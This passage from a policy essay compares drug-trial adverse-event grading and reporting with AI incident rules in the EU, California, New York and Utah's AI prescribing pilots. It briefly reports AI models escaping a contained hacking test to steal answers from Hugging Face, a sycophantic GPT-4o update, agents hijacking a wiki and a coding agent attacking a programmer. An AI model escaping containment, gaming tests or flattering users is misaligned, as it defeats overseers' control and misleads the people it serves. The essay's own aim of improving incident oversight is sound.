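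In the invented case of the woman with psychosis, the hospital and the developer each hold part of the information for such a report. The hospital knows the patient, the event and probably the name of the chatbot. The developer has the chat log and the model version, but may never learn that she went into hospital. The hospital could put together the minimum for a drug-style report on the day she was admitted, but the developer couldn't start until somebody told it what had happened.

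### The AI rules side by side

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports for companies that choose to sign it.

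California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. These two laws and a third in Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Causal standard | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
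|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials (E2A) | A serious and unexpected reaction | Reasonable possibility | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Drug regulators | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Causal link, direct or indirect, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 2 days for infrastructure and widespread infringements, 10 for deaths, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authority | No |
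| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Known or reasonably suspected | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, otherwise 15 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death after theft of or tampering with a model, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception by a model | Harm must have resulted, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
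| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | The same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from January 2027 |

Article 73 has no practical effect yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* give the same dates for incident reporting. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

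The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) went out for comment in September 2025 with several lists of examples unfinished. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 postponement.

### How close are the triggers to "serious" in drug safety?

For physical and mental harm, they are very close. Under the European Commission's draft, serious harm includes a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, impairment of a body function, birth defects and a psychological disease that disrupts daily life. The draft takes much of this list from guidance on medical devices. The woman's nine-day admission would qualify on two of these grounds.

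There may be no duty to report it. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably wouldn't apply. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have 15 days to report from when it became aware of the model's involvement, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In California there would almost certainly be nothing to report, even if she had died, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it and the harm wouldn't count as catastrophic. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas in a drug trial the unexplained death of one patient is the most urgent kind of case.

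The draft departs from drug safety practice on rights. The Act refers to any infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission wants reports only of significant interference "on a large scale", such as a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. It wants to avoid sending authorities many reports that need no action. Seriousness therefore depends partly on the number of victims, as severity does in the MIT tracker. The case of the student whom police handcuffed over a bag of chips would probably fall outside the rights trigger, even if the weapons detector were a high-risk system in Europe. The draft isn't entirely consistent, since its examples of indirect harm include one person who loses a loan because of a wrong credit score.

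Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to be reportable on its own. The draft's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. A two-day regional phone outage was hard to grade on Agarwal and Nene's scale, but it would be fairly easy to classify here because the network came back. The provider would have nothing to report unless the outage also caused one of the other harms. If nobody knows after two days whether the damage is permanent, the provider should send an initial report.

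The OECD's definitions, which the draft quotes, call an AI incident serious if it causes a death, other serious harm, or disruption of infrastructure, which must again be irreversible. The OECD's common reporting framework lists 29 details to record about an incident. Using the framework is voluntary, but anyone who uses it must record seven of them. The Commission wants reports under Article 73 to align with the OECD's work where possible, which would at least let researchers compare European reports with incidents from the news.

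### Who decides that the AI was involved?

Under the Commission's draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without it. This wording usefully covers a chatbot that prolonged a psychosis without starting it. But like CSET's test, it works poorly when two systems are faulty. In the welfare example, each provider could honestly conclude that its own system made no difference.

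In most cases the provider makes this judgment about its own product. Companies that deploy a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident, and the draft gives them 24 hours. This duty covers a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool, but not one that treats a patient harmed by a chatbot she used at home, because that hospital didn't deploy the chatbot. Signatories of the Code must watch news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But neither set of rules has a provision like the one in drug safety that makes a doctor's suspicion enough for an event to be reportable.

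The draft is stronger on preserving evidence. A provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Such alterations include updating software, overwriting training data and changing logs. Without this rule, an engineer who wanted to rerun the conversation might find that the old model no longer existed.

A report under the Code covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. The company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. This is a fairly complete case report, though it omits other possible causes, such as the illness, drugs or sleep loss that complicate nearly every psychiatric case. The state laws require much less. Arnold and Llerena describe reports under those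 laws as little more than a date and a brief summary.

### The first incidents under these rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in an environment without internet access. The models escaped, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

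Arnold and Llerena conclude that US state laws arguably didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception trigger could apply. It requires that a model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each condition is open to argument, and the last is the hardest to meet. Their main objection is that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until it has investigated, yet the report is supposed to help start the investigation. This seems right. Under E2A, a company reports even if its file is incomplete.

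Lawyers and analysts also disagree about European law. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rules apply when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

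Drug regulation takes the opposite approach. E2A's seven-day deadline applies to drugs that regulators have not yet approved, because a bad reaction at that stage may be a reason to stop the trial. An exemption for unreleased AI models made sense when a model in testing couldn't hurt anyone outside the company, but it is much harder to defend now.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach anyway. It later filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody has explained which obligation that report came under. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. If the Commission has to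 ask how many incidents there were, it probably isn't getting enough information from the reports it already receives.

### Could a system card define what is expected?

None of the AI rules has an equivalent of expectedness. If the harm is serious, a provider has to report the hundredth case of a well-known failure as quickly as the first. A strange new behaviour that causes little harm may not need to be reported.

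The Commission's draft comes close by treating a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than its technical documentation states. But a malfunction is only one way an incident can arise, and a harm that the documentation mentions is still reportable. Arnold and Llerena come closer in their proposals for reform. They want reporting to focus on information that would change how governments and the public understand the risks, including unexpected events, and they accept that some kinds of event will matter less once people understand them well. But they don't name a document for deciding which events are unexpected.

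Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. The card is an obvious candidate for judging whether a harm was expected, though nobody appears to have proposed this use. Like an Investigator's Brochure, it is written by the company, covers a particular product, and often gives figures for how frequently something went wrong.

But most of those figures come from tests, whereas a brochure also describes what happened to patients. Suppose the developer of the woman's chatbot had written in its card that the model sometimes agrees with false beliefs in long conversations. The developer might argue that her psychosis was therefore expected. Under E2A's standard it was unexpected, because nine days in hospital is more specific and more severe than a bad reply. To work as a reference document, the card would need to list harms to users with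 a severity grade for each, and the developer would have to update it after release. It would also need separate lists for different products, because a companion app and a coding assistant can run on the same model but pose very different risks. E2A similarly allows separate brochures when a drug has several uses.

Copying the drug rule too closely also carries a risk, because once a card listed suicides among users, another suicide would no longer need an urgent report. Drug regulators can accept something like this because companies also send them periodic safety summaries, and because the regulators weighed each drug's benefits against its known harms before approving it, which nobody has done for chatbots. For now, it seems safer to use expectedness to add reports than to remove them. Developers would report every death with a suspected link, expected or not, and also unexpected behaviour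 that had caused only minor harm.

### Mandatory reports for severe events, voluntary for the rest

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a different way to limit the number of reports. They reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared the designs of 11, including those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring AI developers to report only a narrow set of very severe events at first, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. Regulators would review the criteria regularly and widen them as they gained experience, the way the FDA did with Sentinel, its monitoring system for medical products.

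They argue for starting narrow because vague or broad criteria produce many poor reports, which hide the important ones. A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 70,000 people a week for every 100 million users. The US drug regulator received about 40,000 reports a week in 2025 for all medicines combined, so a single chatbot could generate more reports than that if every worrying conversation were reportable.

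The opposite risk is that people don't report at all. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems miss events and receive incomplete accounts. A developer may also fear lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, which is reasonable when families are already suing over suicides. Proposed remedies include confidential channels and legal protection for companies that report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. In US aviation, people who report to NASA's voluntary reporting system get some immunity from penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. The EU offers weaker protection. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't give the reporter immunity.

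In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) doubt that one system can both help people learn from incidents and punish those responsible. Systems in the nine safety-critical industries they studied rarely combine the two, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems instead. They also show that high reporting rates are possible. By one estimate, the US aviation authority's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one channel, but air traffic staff supply another 7% and add details to a further 7%.

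AI harms will probably be harder to capture than bird strikes, because a pilot knows when a bird has hit the plane, but a doctor may never ask a psychotic patient about chatbots. Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since a reporting duty works only if people can recognise a reportable event. They also concede that focusing narrowly on the most severe events could divert scarce resources to more speculative harms. Reports of bias, which they mention as an existing risk, would then be mostly voluntary, and people often don't know that an algorithm has unfairly rejected them.

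Mandatory reporting doesn't solve the recognition problem either. US manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to medical devices, including those that use AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's reports on roughly 950 such devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The others could be safe, or their failures could be going unrecognised because when software overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, nobody thinks of the missed diagnosis as a device failure.

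## How do grades change decisions about a drug, and could they do so for AI?

A severity score is relevant to a decision if people have agreed in advance to act differently depending on the score. In a cancer trial, recording a patient's diarrhoea as grade 3 instead of grade 2 can lead researchers to interrupt her treatment or stop them from giving the next patients a higher dose. No developer or regulator appears to have promised to do anything differently when an incident in the MIT AI Incident Tracker moves from level 2 to level 3.

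### From a grade to a dose

Researchers usually use the first trial of a cancer drug in people to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Before the trial starts, they define the *dose-limiting toxicities*, the side effects that will stop them from raising the dose. A typical definition covers most side effects of grade 3 or higher in the first few weeks of treatment, with exceptions for those that doctors can treat easily. A problem that clearly has a cause other than the drug usually doesn't count, so the rule depends on cause as well as severity.

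Grades also guide the treatment of individual patients. Trastuzumab emtansine, a breast cancer drug, can lower a patient's platelet count. Its US prescribing information sets out how doctors should respond if the patient's cancer has spread. If the count falls to between 25,000 and 50,000 per cubic millimetre (grade 3), they wait until it recovers to 75,000 and then give the same dose again. If it falls below 25,000 (grade 4), they wait for the same recovery but then lower the dose from 3.6 to 3.0 milligrams per kilogram.

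Version 6.0 of the CTCAE moved a platelet count of 20,000 from grade 4 to grade 3, so a doctor who followed only the grades would now usually repeat the full dose instead of lowering it. The prescribing information prevents this by printing the counts next to the grades.

Clear rules can also keep a trial going. According to Myshko, Laura Esserman, who directs a breast care centre in San Francisco, says the new eye scales in the I-SPY 2 trial let researchers test new antibody-drug conjugates despite evidence that some of them harm the eye.

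Stopping rules apply to the whole trial. A protocol might require a pause after any death the drug may have caused, or when more than a set share of patients have had a grade 4 reaction.

### Three patients at a time

The traditional way to find the dose is the 3+3 design. Researchers give three patients the same dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, the researchers treat three more patients at the same dose, and raise it only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or three of the first three patients have one, that dose is too toxic.

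If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance that the dose goes up is:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one does and none of the next three does. If each patient's risk is 30%, the sum is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 0.49.

| True risk of a dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that the dose goes up |
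|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

When a dose harms 30% of patients this badly, the researchers would still raise it about half the time. They would also stop about one time in 11 at a dose that harms only 10%.

These figures assume that every clinician grades every side effect correctly. With clear criteria, clinicians can settle whether a patient's diarrhoea was grade 2 or grade 3, but they still can't tell what would have happened to the next hundred patients. Even a dose with a true risk of 63% would leave the first three patients unharmed about one time in 20. AI tests have the same problem. In the security test, the rise in the most severe runs from one in 50 to three in 50 could be due to chance.

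### What newer designs changed

Newer designs let researchers keep collecting data on a dose instead of rejecting it for good after a few patients. In the continual reassessment method, statisticians assume a curve relating dose to the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity. They update the curve after each group of patients, and the next group gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target such as 20% or 30%. The trial continues until it reaches its planned maximum size, as *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* explains.

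In the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, researchers compare the share of patients harmed at the current dose with two boundaries instead of using the curve. For a target of 30%, the boundaries are 23.6% and 35.8%, according to *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial*. If one of six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity (16.7%), the dose goes up. If two do (33.3%), it stays the same, and if three do (50%), it goes down. In a 3+3 trial, two would be enough to reject the dose.

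The boundaries come from comparing three possible values for the true risk, as *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* describes: the target, a value that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high. For a target of 30%, researchers commonly use 18% and 42% for the other two. The lower boundary is the observed share that true risks of 18% and 30% would explain equally well:

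ln(0.82 / 0.70) / ln((0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)) ≈ 0.236

The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives the upper boundary.

Researchers learn no more from six patients under BOIN than under the 3+3 design. If they treat patients in groups of three, both designs move up from a dose with a true risk of 30% within the first six patients 49% of the time. But a BOIN trial can come back down, treat more patients and correct the mistake. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* describes BOIN as similar to the 3+3 design in simplicity and better at finding the right dose.

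### How much harm is acceptable?

A target of 30% can make sense for people with advanced cancer and few other options. It would be unthinkable in a vaccine trial, where the volunteers are healthy and many would never have caught the disease. In 2007, the FDA published a separate grading scale for such volunteers, and it is much stricter in places:

| Finding in a woman | CTCAE version 5.0 | FDA vaccine scale |
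|---|---|---|
| Platelets at 80,000 per cubic millimetre | 1 | 3 |
| Haemoglobin of 9 g/dL | 2 | 3 |
| Fever of 38.7°C | 1 | 2 |
| Fever of 39.2°C | 2 | 3 |

Vaccine trials may also stop sooner. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after one volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. A single case like that would probably not stop a trial in dying patients.

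The FDA scale builds the lower tolerance for harm into the grades. For AI, it seems better to keep the grades the same for both kinds of product and change the threshold at which somebody has to act. A nine-day psychiatric admission is equally severe whether the patient was using a chatbot for fun or because her county has no psychiatrist. A regulator could still pause the entertainment product after fewer such admissions, and researchers could compare the two products' records.

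### What is the "dose" of an AI system?

An AI system has no single equivalent of a drug's dose. Developers can change the number of users, the length of conversations, the tools a model may use and how closely people check its work. Giving a chatbot to ten times as many people doesn't make it more dangerous for each of them, so it is more like enrolling more patients than raising the dose. Letting a medical AI system act without a doctor's approval does increase the risk to each patient, so it is closer to raising the dose.

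The statistics are harder to transfer than the rules. Dose-finding trials assume that more of a drug causes more toxicity, whereas a new AI model can be safer than the old one in medical conversations and worse in financial ones. But a developer can still agree in advance what it will do at each grade of harm:

| Decision in a drug trial | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Raise the dose | Let the system act with less human review |
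| Treat more patients at the same dose | Stay at the current stage and collect more cases |
| Interrupt treatment | Switch off the feature involved |
| Lower the dose | Restore human review or return to an older model |
| Resume treatment | Retest the corrected system, then restore access |

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after its release because it flattered users excessively, and returned to an older model. The company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but other tests and early user feedback had looked good. It had no test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch. This commitment is useful but doesn't specify how severe a problem has to be. Returning to an older model can also bring back old faults, so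 that model needs retesting too.

Some developers already have release rules with named levels, but these mostly concern what a model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. The framework is about harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so one user's hospital admission wouldn't change a model's level, even if the chatbot had clearly caused it.

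### Do grades matter in Utah's prescribing pilots?

Utah has come closer to running an AI product like a drug trial. In October 2026, it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. These limits reduce the potential severity of harm from the start.

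Two other pilots cover renewals of existing prescriptions. Doctronic's system can renew nearly 200 common medicines, while Legion's is limited to psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. All three pilots loosen medical review in stages:

| Pilot | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor checks each one afterwards | Doctor checks a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly |
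| Doctronic | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | Monthly |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly |

The published descriptions of these stages don't mention a severity grade that would keep a system from advancing. Legion has the clearest rule. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The rule as described counts every disagreement equally, so the system would pass the first stage with four renewals that could have killed someone but fail with five trivial disagreements.

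Doctronic's stages are vaguer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists benchmarks such as agreement with doctors, successful transmission to the pharmacy and, later, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. It doesn't give a threshold for any of them.

The results after five months show why an agreement rate isn't enough. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctronic would have failed Legion's test, but that may not mean it was dangerous, because a missing laboratory result matters much more for some medicines than for others. Doctronic's list includes both vitamin D and apixaban,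 which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and the agreement rate counts a disagreement about either one the same.

The AI also sent 28% of all cases to a doctor without recommending a renewal, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, but strict rules can make a patient wait longer for medicine she needs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, Doctronic had used a published scale to rate its disagreements as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the system must show "consistent safety" before it can move to the pilot's second stage,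 and that officials can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The ratings probably influence these decisions, but no published rule links a particular rating to a particular action.

Such a rule would be easy to add. For example, one disagreement rated severe could return the system to the first stage, and two rated moderate about the same medicine could remove that medicine from the list. Legion's pilot already applies a similar rule to individual patients. Its system must refer anyone with suicidal thoughts or severe adverse effects to a human clinician.

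Even with better rules, the early stages would include few patients. Suppose Nolla's system would make a dangerous choice for one patient in 200. The first 100 patients would have a 61% chance of including no such case. After 500 more patients, the chance of still having seen none would fall to about 5%, if the doctors recognise every dangerous choice and the company doesn't change the system in the meantime. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. A substantial update should therefore send the system back to an earlier stage, or at least through the earlier cases again.

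Setting a limit based on benefit would also be hard. Most Utah counties lack enough mental health providers, so access to prescriptions could be very valuable. But the state doesn't yet have robust evidence of Doctronic's benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

Utah's proposed permanent rules don't sort systems by severity either, but by how much freedom a system has. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law from November 2026 with three classes: systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. A system that prescribes acne treatment and one that prescribes heart medicine could fall into the same class, even if a mistake by one could do much more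 damage.

### People who never agreed to take part

Patients in a cancer trial consent after hearing about the known risks. Doctronic's patients also consent, and can ask for a human doctor at any point. But a pedestrian doesn't agree to share the road with a self-driving car, and a woman whose welfare payments stop because of an algorithm may not know it. Many chatbot users have accepted terms of service without learning anything useful about the risk of delusions.

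Grades can help set a stricter limit on harm to people who never agreed to use an AI system. A developer might tolerate several minor losses among volunteers who chose an experimental financial assistant, but switch off a feature the first time it emptied a stranger's account. Grading can't replace consent, however, and even a careful scale for wrongly stopped welfare payments doesn't make it fair to test the system on people who can't refuse. For public services, an elected body or regulator could set the limits after hearing from the people affected, and people should be able to have a person decide their case instead.

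### Who assigns the grade?

If a grade can delay a launch, the developer has a reason to choose a lower one. The 3+3 trial design illustrates the possible effect. If the true risk of a dose-limiting toxicity is 30% but clinicians record one in five of these toxicities as grade 2, the apparent risk is 24%. Without anyone omitting a patient or inventing a result, the chance of raising the dose increases from 49% to 62%.

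Drug companies have the same incentive. One protection is that doctors at the hospitals running the trial usually grade the side effects. Many trials also have an independent data and safety monitoring board, whose members have no financial stake in the drug. They can see results that the company's staff don't, including who received the drug and who received a placebo, and can recommend pausing the trial. The company usually makes the final decision, but if it ignored the board, it would have to justify that to regulators.

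Utah's pilots have less separation between the company and its reviewers. Doctronic supplied the risk ratings for its own disagreements. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing its pilot. Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcome "resulting from" a renewal once it learns of one, so the company is the first to judge whether the renewal caused the outcome.

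Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's criticism that there were no plans to independently evaluate Doctronic's system after deployment. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes a later expansion that includes outside evaluators. Utah has contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows state-approved auditors to receive anonymised data on individual patients for statistical checks.

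The contract also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Mello had objected that Doctronic's terms disclaimed it. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent injuries, but it may also make the company more reluctant to record an injury as severe.

Outside reviewers won't correct lenient grades if they see only the grades. They need to regrade a random sample of cases using the original conversations and medical records, without knowing the company's ratings or how close the product is to its limit. The sample should include cases the company rated as harmless, since lenient grading would hide the most harm there.

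They also need some power to act on what they find. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer at the first stage, but it won't apply once the AI renews prescriptions by itself, and the board can only advise. An independent board for AI should at least be able to keep a system at its current stage until the developer has answered the board's questions.

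## What does grading one event at a time miss?

Researchers usually summarise a cancer trial's side effects in a table that shows the worst grade each patient reached. Suppose one patient has grade 3 diarrhoea for a day, and another has grade 2 diarrhoea, with four to six extra bowel movements daily, for a year. The first patient's diarrhoea counts as more severe in the table, though most people would choose it over the second patient's. The second patient's may not appear at all, because many tables cover only high grades.

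*Beyond maximum grade* (Thanarajasingam, Minasian and Baron, 2018), the report of an international commission on blood cancers, criticises these tables for not showing when a side effect began, how it developed or whether it built up with repeated doses. This mattered less when most patients had a fixed number of rounds of chemotherapy. Many people with blood cancer now take a drug for years, and those with chronic myelogenous leukaemia can expect to live about as long as other people their age.

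Dose-finding trials have a similar problem, because they usually count dose-limiting toxicities only in the first cycle of treatment. In 54 early trials of targeted drugs, grade 2 events such as diarrhoea and fatigue were most common in cycles three to six. Even large trials can report too soon. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares the results of 99 trials when the drug was approved with later results from the same trials. At approval, the odds of an event of grade 3 or higher were 9% higher with the new drug than in the control group. With longer follow-up, they were 29% higher. (Comparing each trial only with its own earlier results gives a smaller increase, of about 10%.)

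### Adding time to the grade

Thanarajasingam, Atherton and colleagues (2016) present a set of graphs and statistical tests called ToxT (Toxicity over Time) in *A novel approach of longitudinal adverse event evaluation in oncology clinical trials*. They tried it on two finished trials. In one, patients took either venlafaxine or a placebo for hot flashes. Before treatment, 13% of the venlafaxine group and 22% of the placebo group had a dry mouth. By the fifth week, the figures were 49% and 2%. A single total for the whole trial would have hidden much of this change, and could have included cases of dry mouth that were present before treatment.

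ToxT can also reduce a patient's whole experience to one number, the area under a graph of grade against time. One day at grade 3 has an area of 3, and a year at grade 2 has an area of 730. In the other trial, which compared two combination treatments for colorectal cancer, the average area for diarrhoea was 4.2 with IROX and 2.9 with FOLFOX.

The area under a graph of a patient's daily grades gives long, mild side effects the weight they lack in the usual tables, but it treats grades as amounts. Two years at grade 1 and six months at grade 4 both have an area of 730, though few patients would consider them equally bad. Death is an even bigger problem, because a patient who died on the tenth day after nine days without side effects would have an area of only 5 unless the statistician had a separate rule for deaths.

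*Early Adverse Event Derived Biomarkers in Predicting Clinical Outcomes* raises two related objections to ToxT: the share of patients at each grade may be more useful than the average grade, and treatment cycles can differ in length. In the colorectal trial, for example, an IROX cycle lasted three weeks and a FOLFOX cycle two, so "one cycle of grade 2 diarrhoea" meant an extra week of it on IROX.

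A simpler solution is to report how long patients spent at each grade, which avoids having to decide how many days at grade 2 equal one at grade 3. *Effectiveness of a phone-based nurse monitoring assessment and intervention for chemotherapy-related toxicity* does this for a trial in which nurses monitored some patients by phone. Those patients had a side effect of grade 3 or higher on 27.7% of days, compared with 30.9% in the control group, and no side effects on 14.4% of days, compared with 9.5%. *Adverse event load, onset, and maximum grade* keeps the worst grade and adds measures of load and time of onset, but researchers still need to work out what counts as a high load.

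### When no single incident is severe enough

AI incident records can miss mild harms in a similar way, except that the harm may be spread over many people instead of many days. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, then tried them on ten cases. The rules have eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

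1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they may for military uses?
3. Did an AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them as a group.
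5. What kinds of harm occurred, and did any reach level 4 ("severe") on the MIT scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An assessor can escalate the incident, issue an alert so that countries can share information, or discard it.

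| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
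| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

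The images and the psychological harm both reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any. One reason is that the criteria were not well suited to rating distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The other is that the scale rates each category separately, so no number of 3s adds up to a 4.

Grouping the events raised their severity ratings. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 of these images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might be level 2 or 3 but that millions of them together reach level 4 or 5. Grouping also brought the psychological harm past the severity criterion. Assessors also don't have to determine whether one particular user would have become ill without the chatbot when they group events, which is useful because they often can't tell. Similarly, a trial can show that a drug caused 50 extra headaches without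 showing whose they were.

However, the paper doesn't explain how two cases that never reached level 4 in any category passed a test that requires level 4. The assessors probably judged the groups by their size and how regulators had reacted, rather than by the written criteria. If so, other assessors could easily disagree. A grouping rule needs its own anchors, such as a number of victims, and a narrow definition of a shared cause. If "the chatbot was too agreeable" counts as one cause, an assessor could combine thousands of unrelated conversations and reach almost any level.

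EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine IT incidents that have the same root cause, but California's SB 53 has no such provision.

### Harm without an incident

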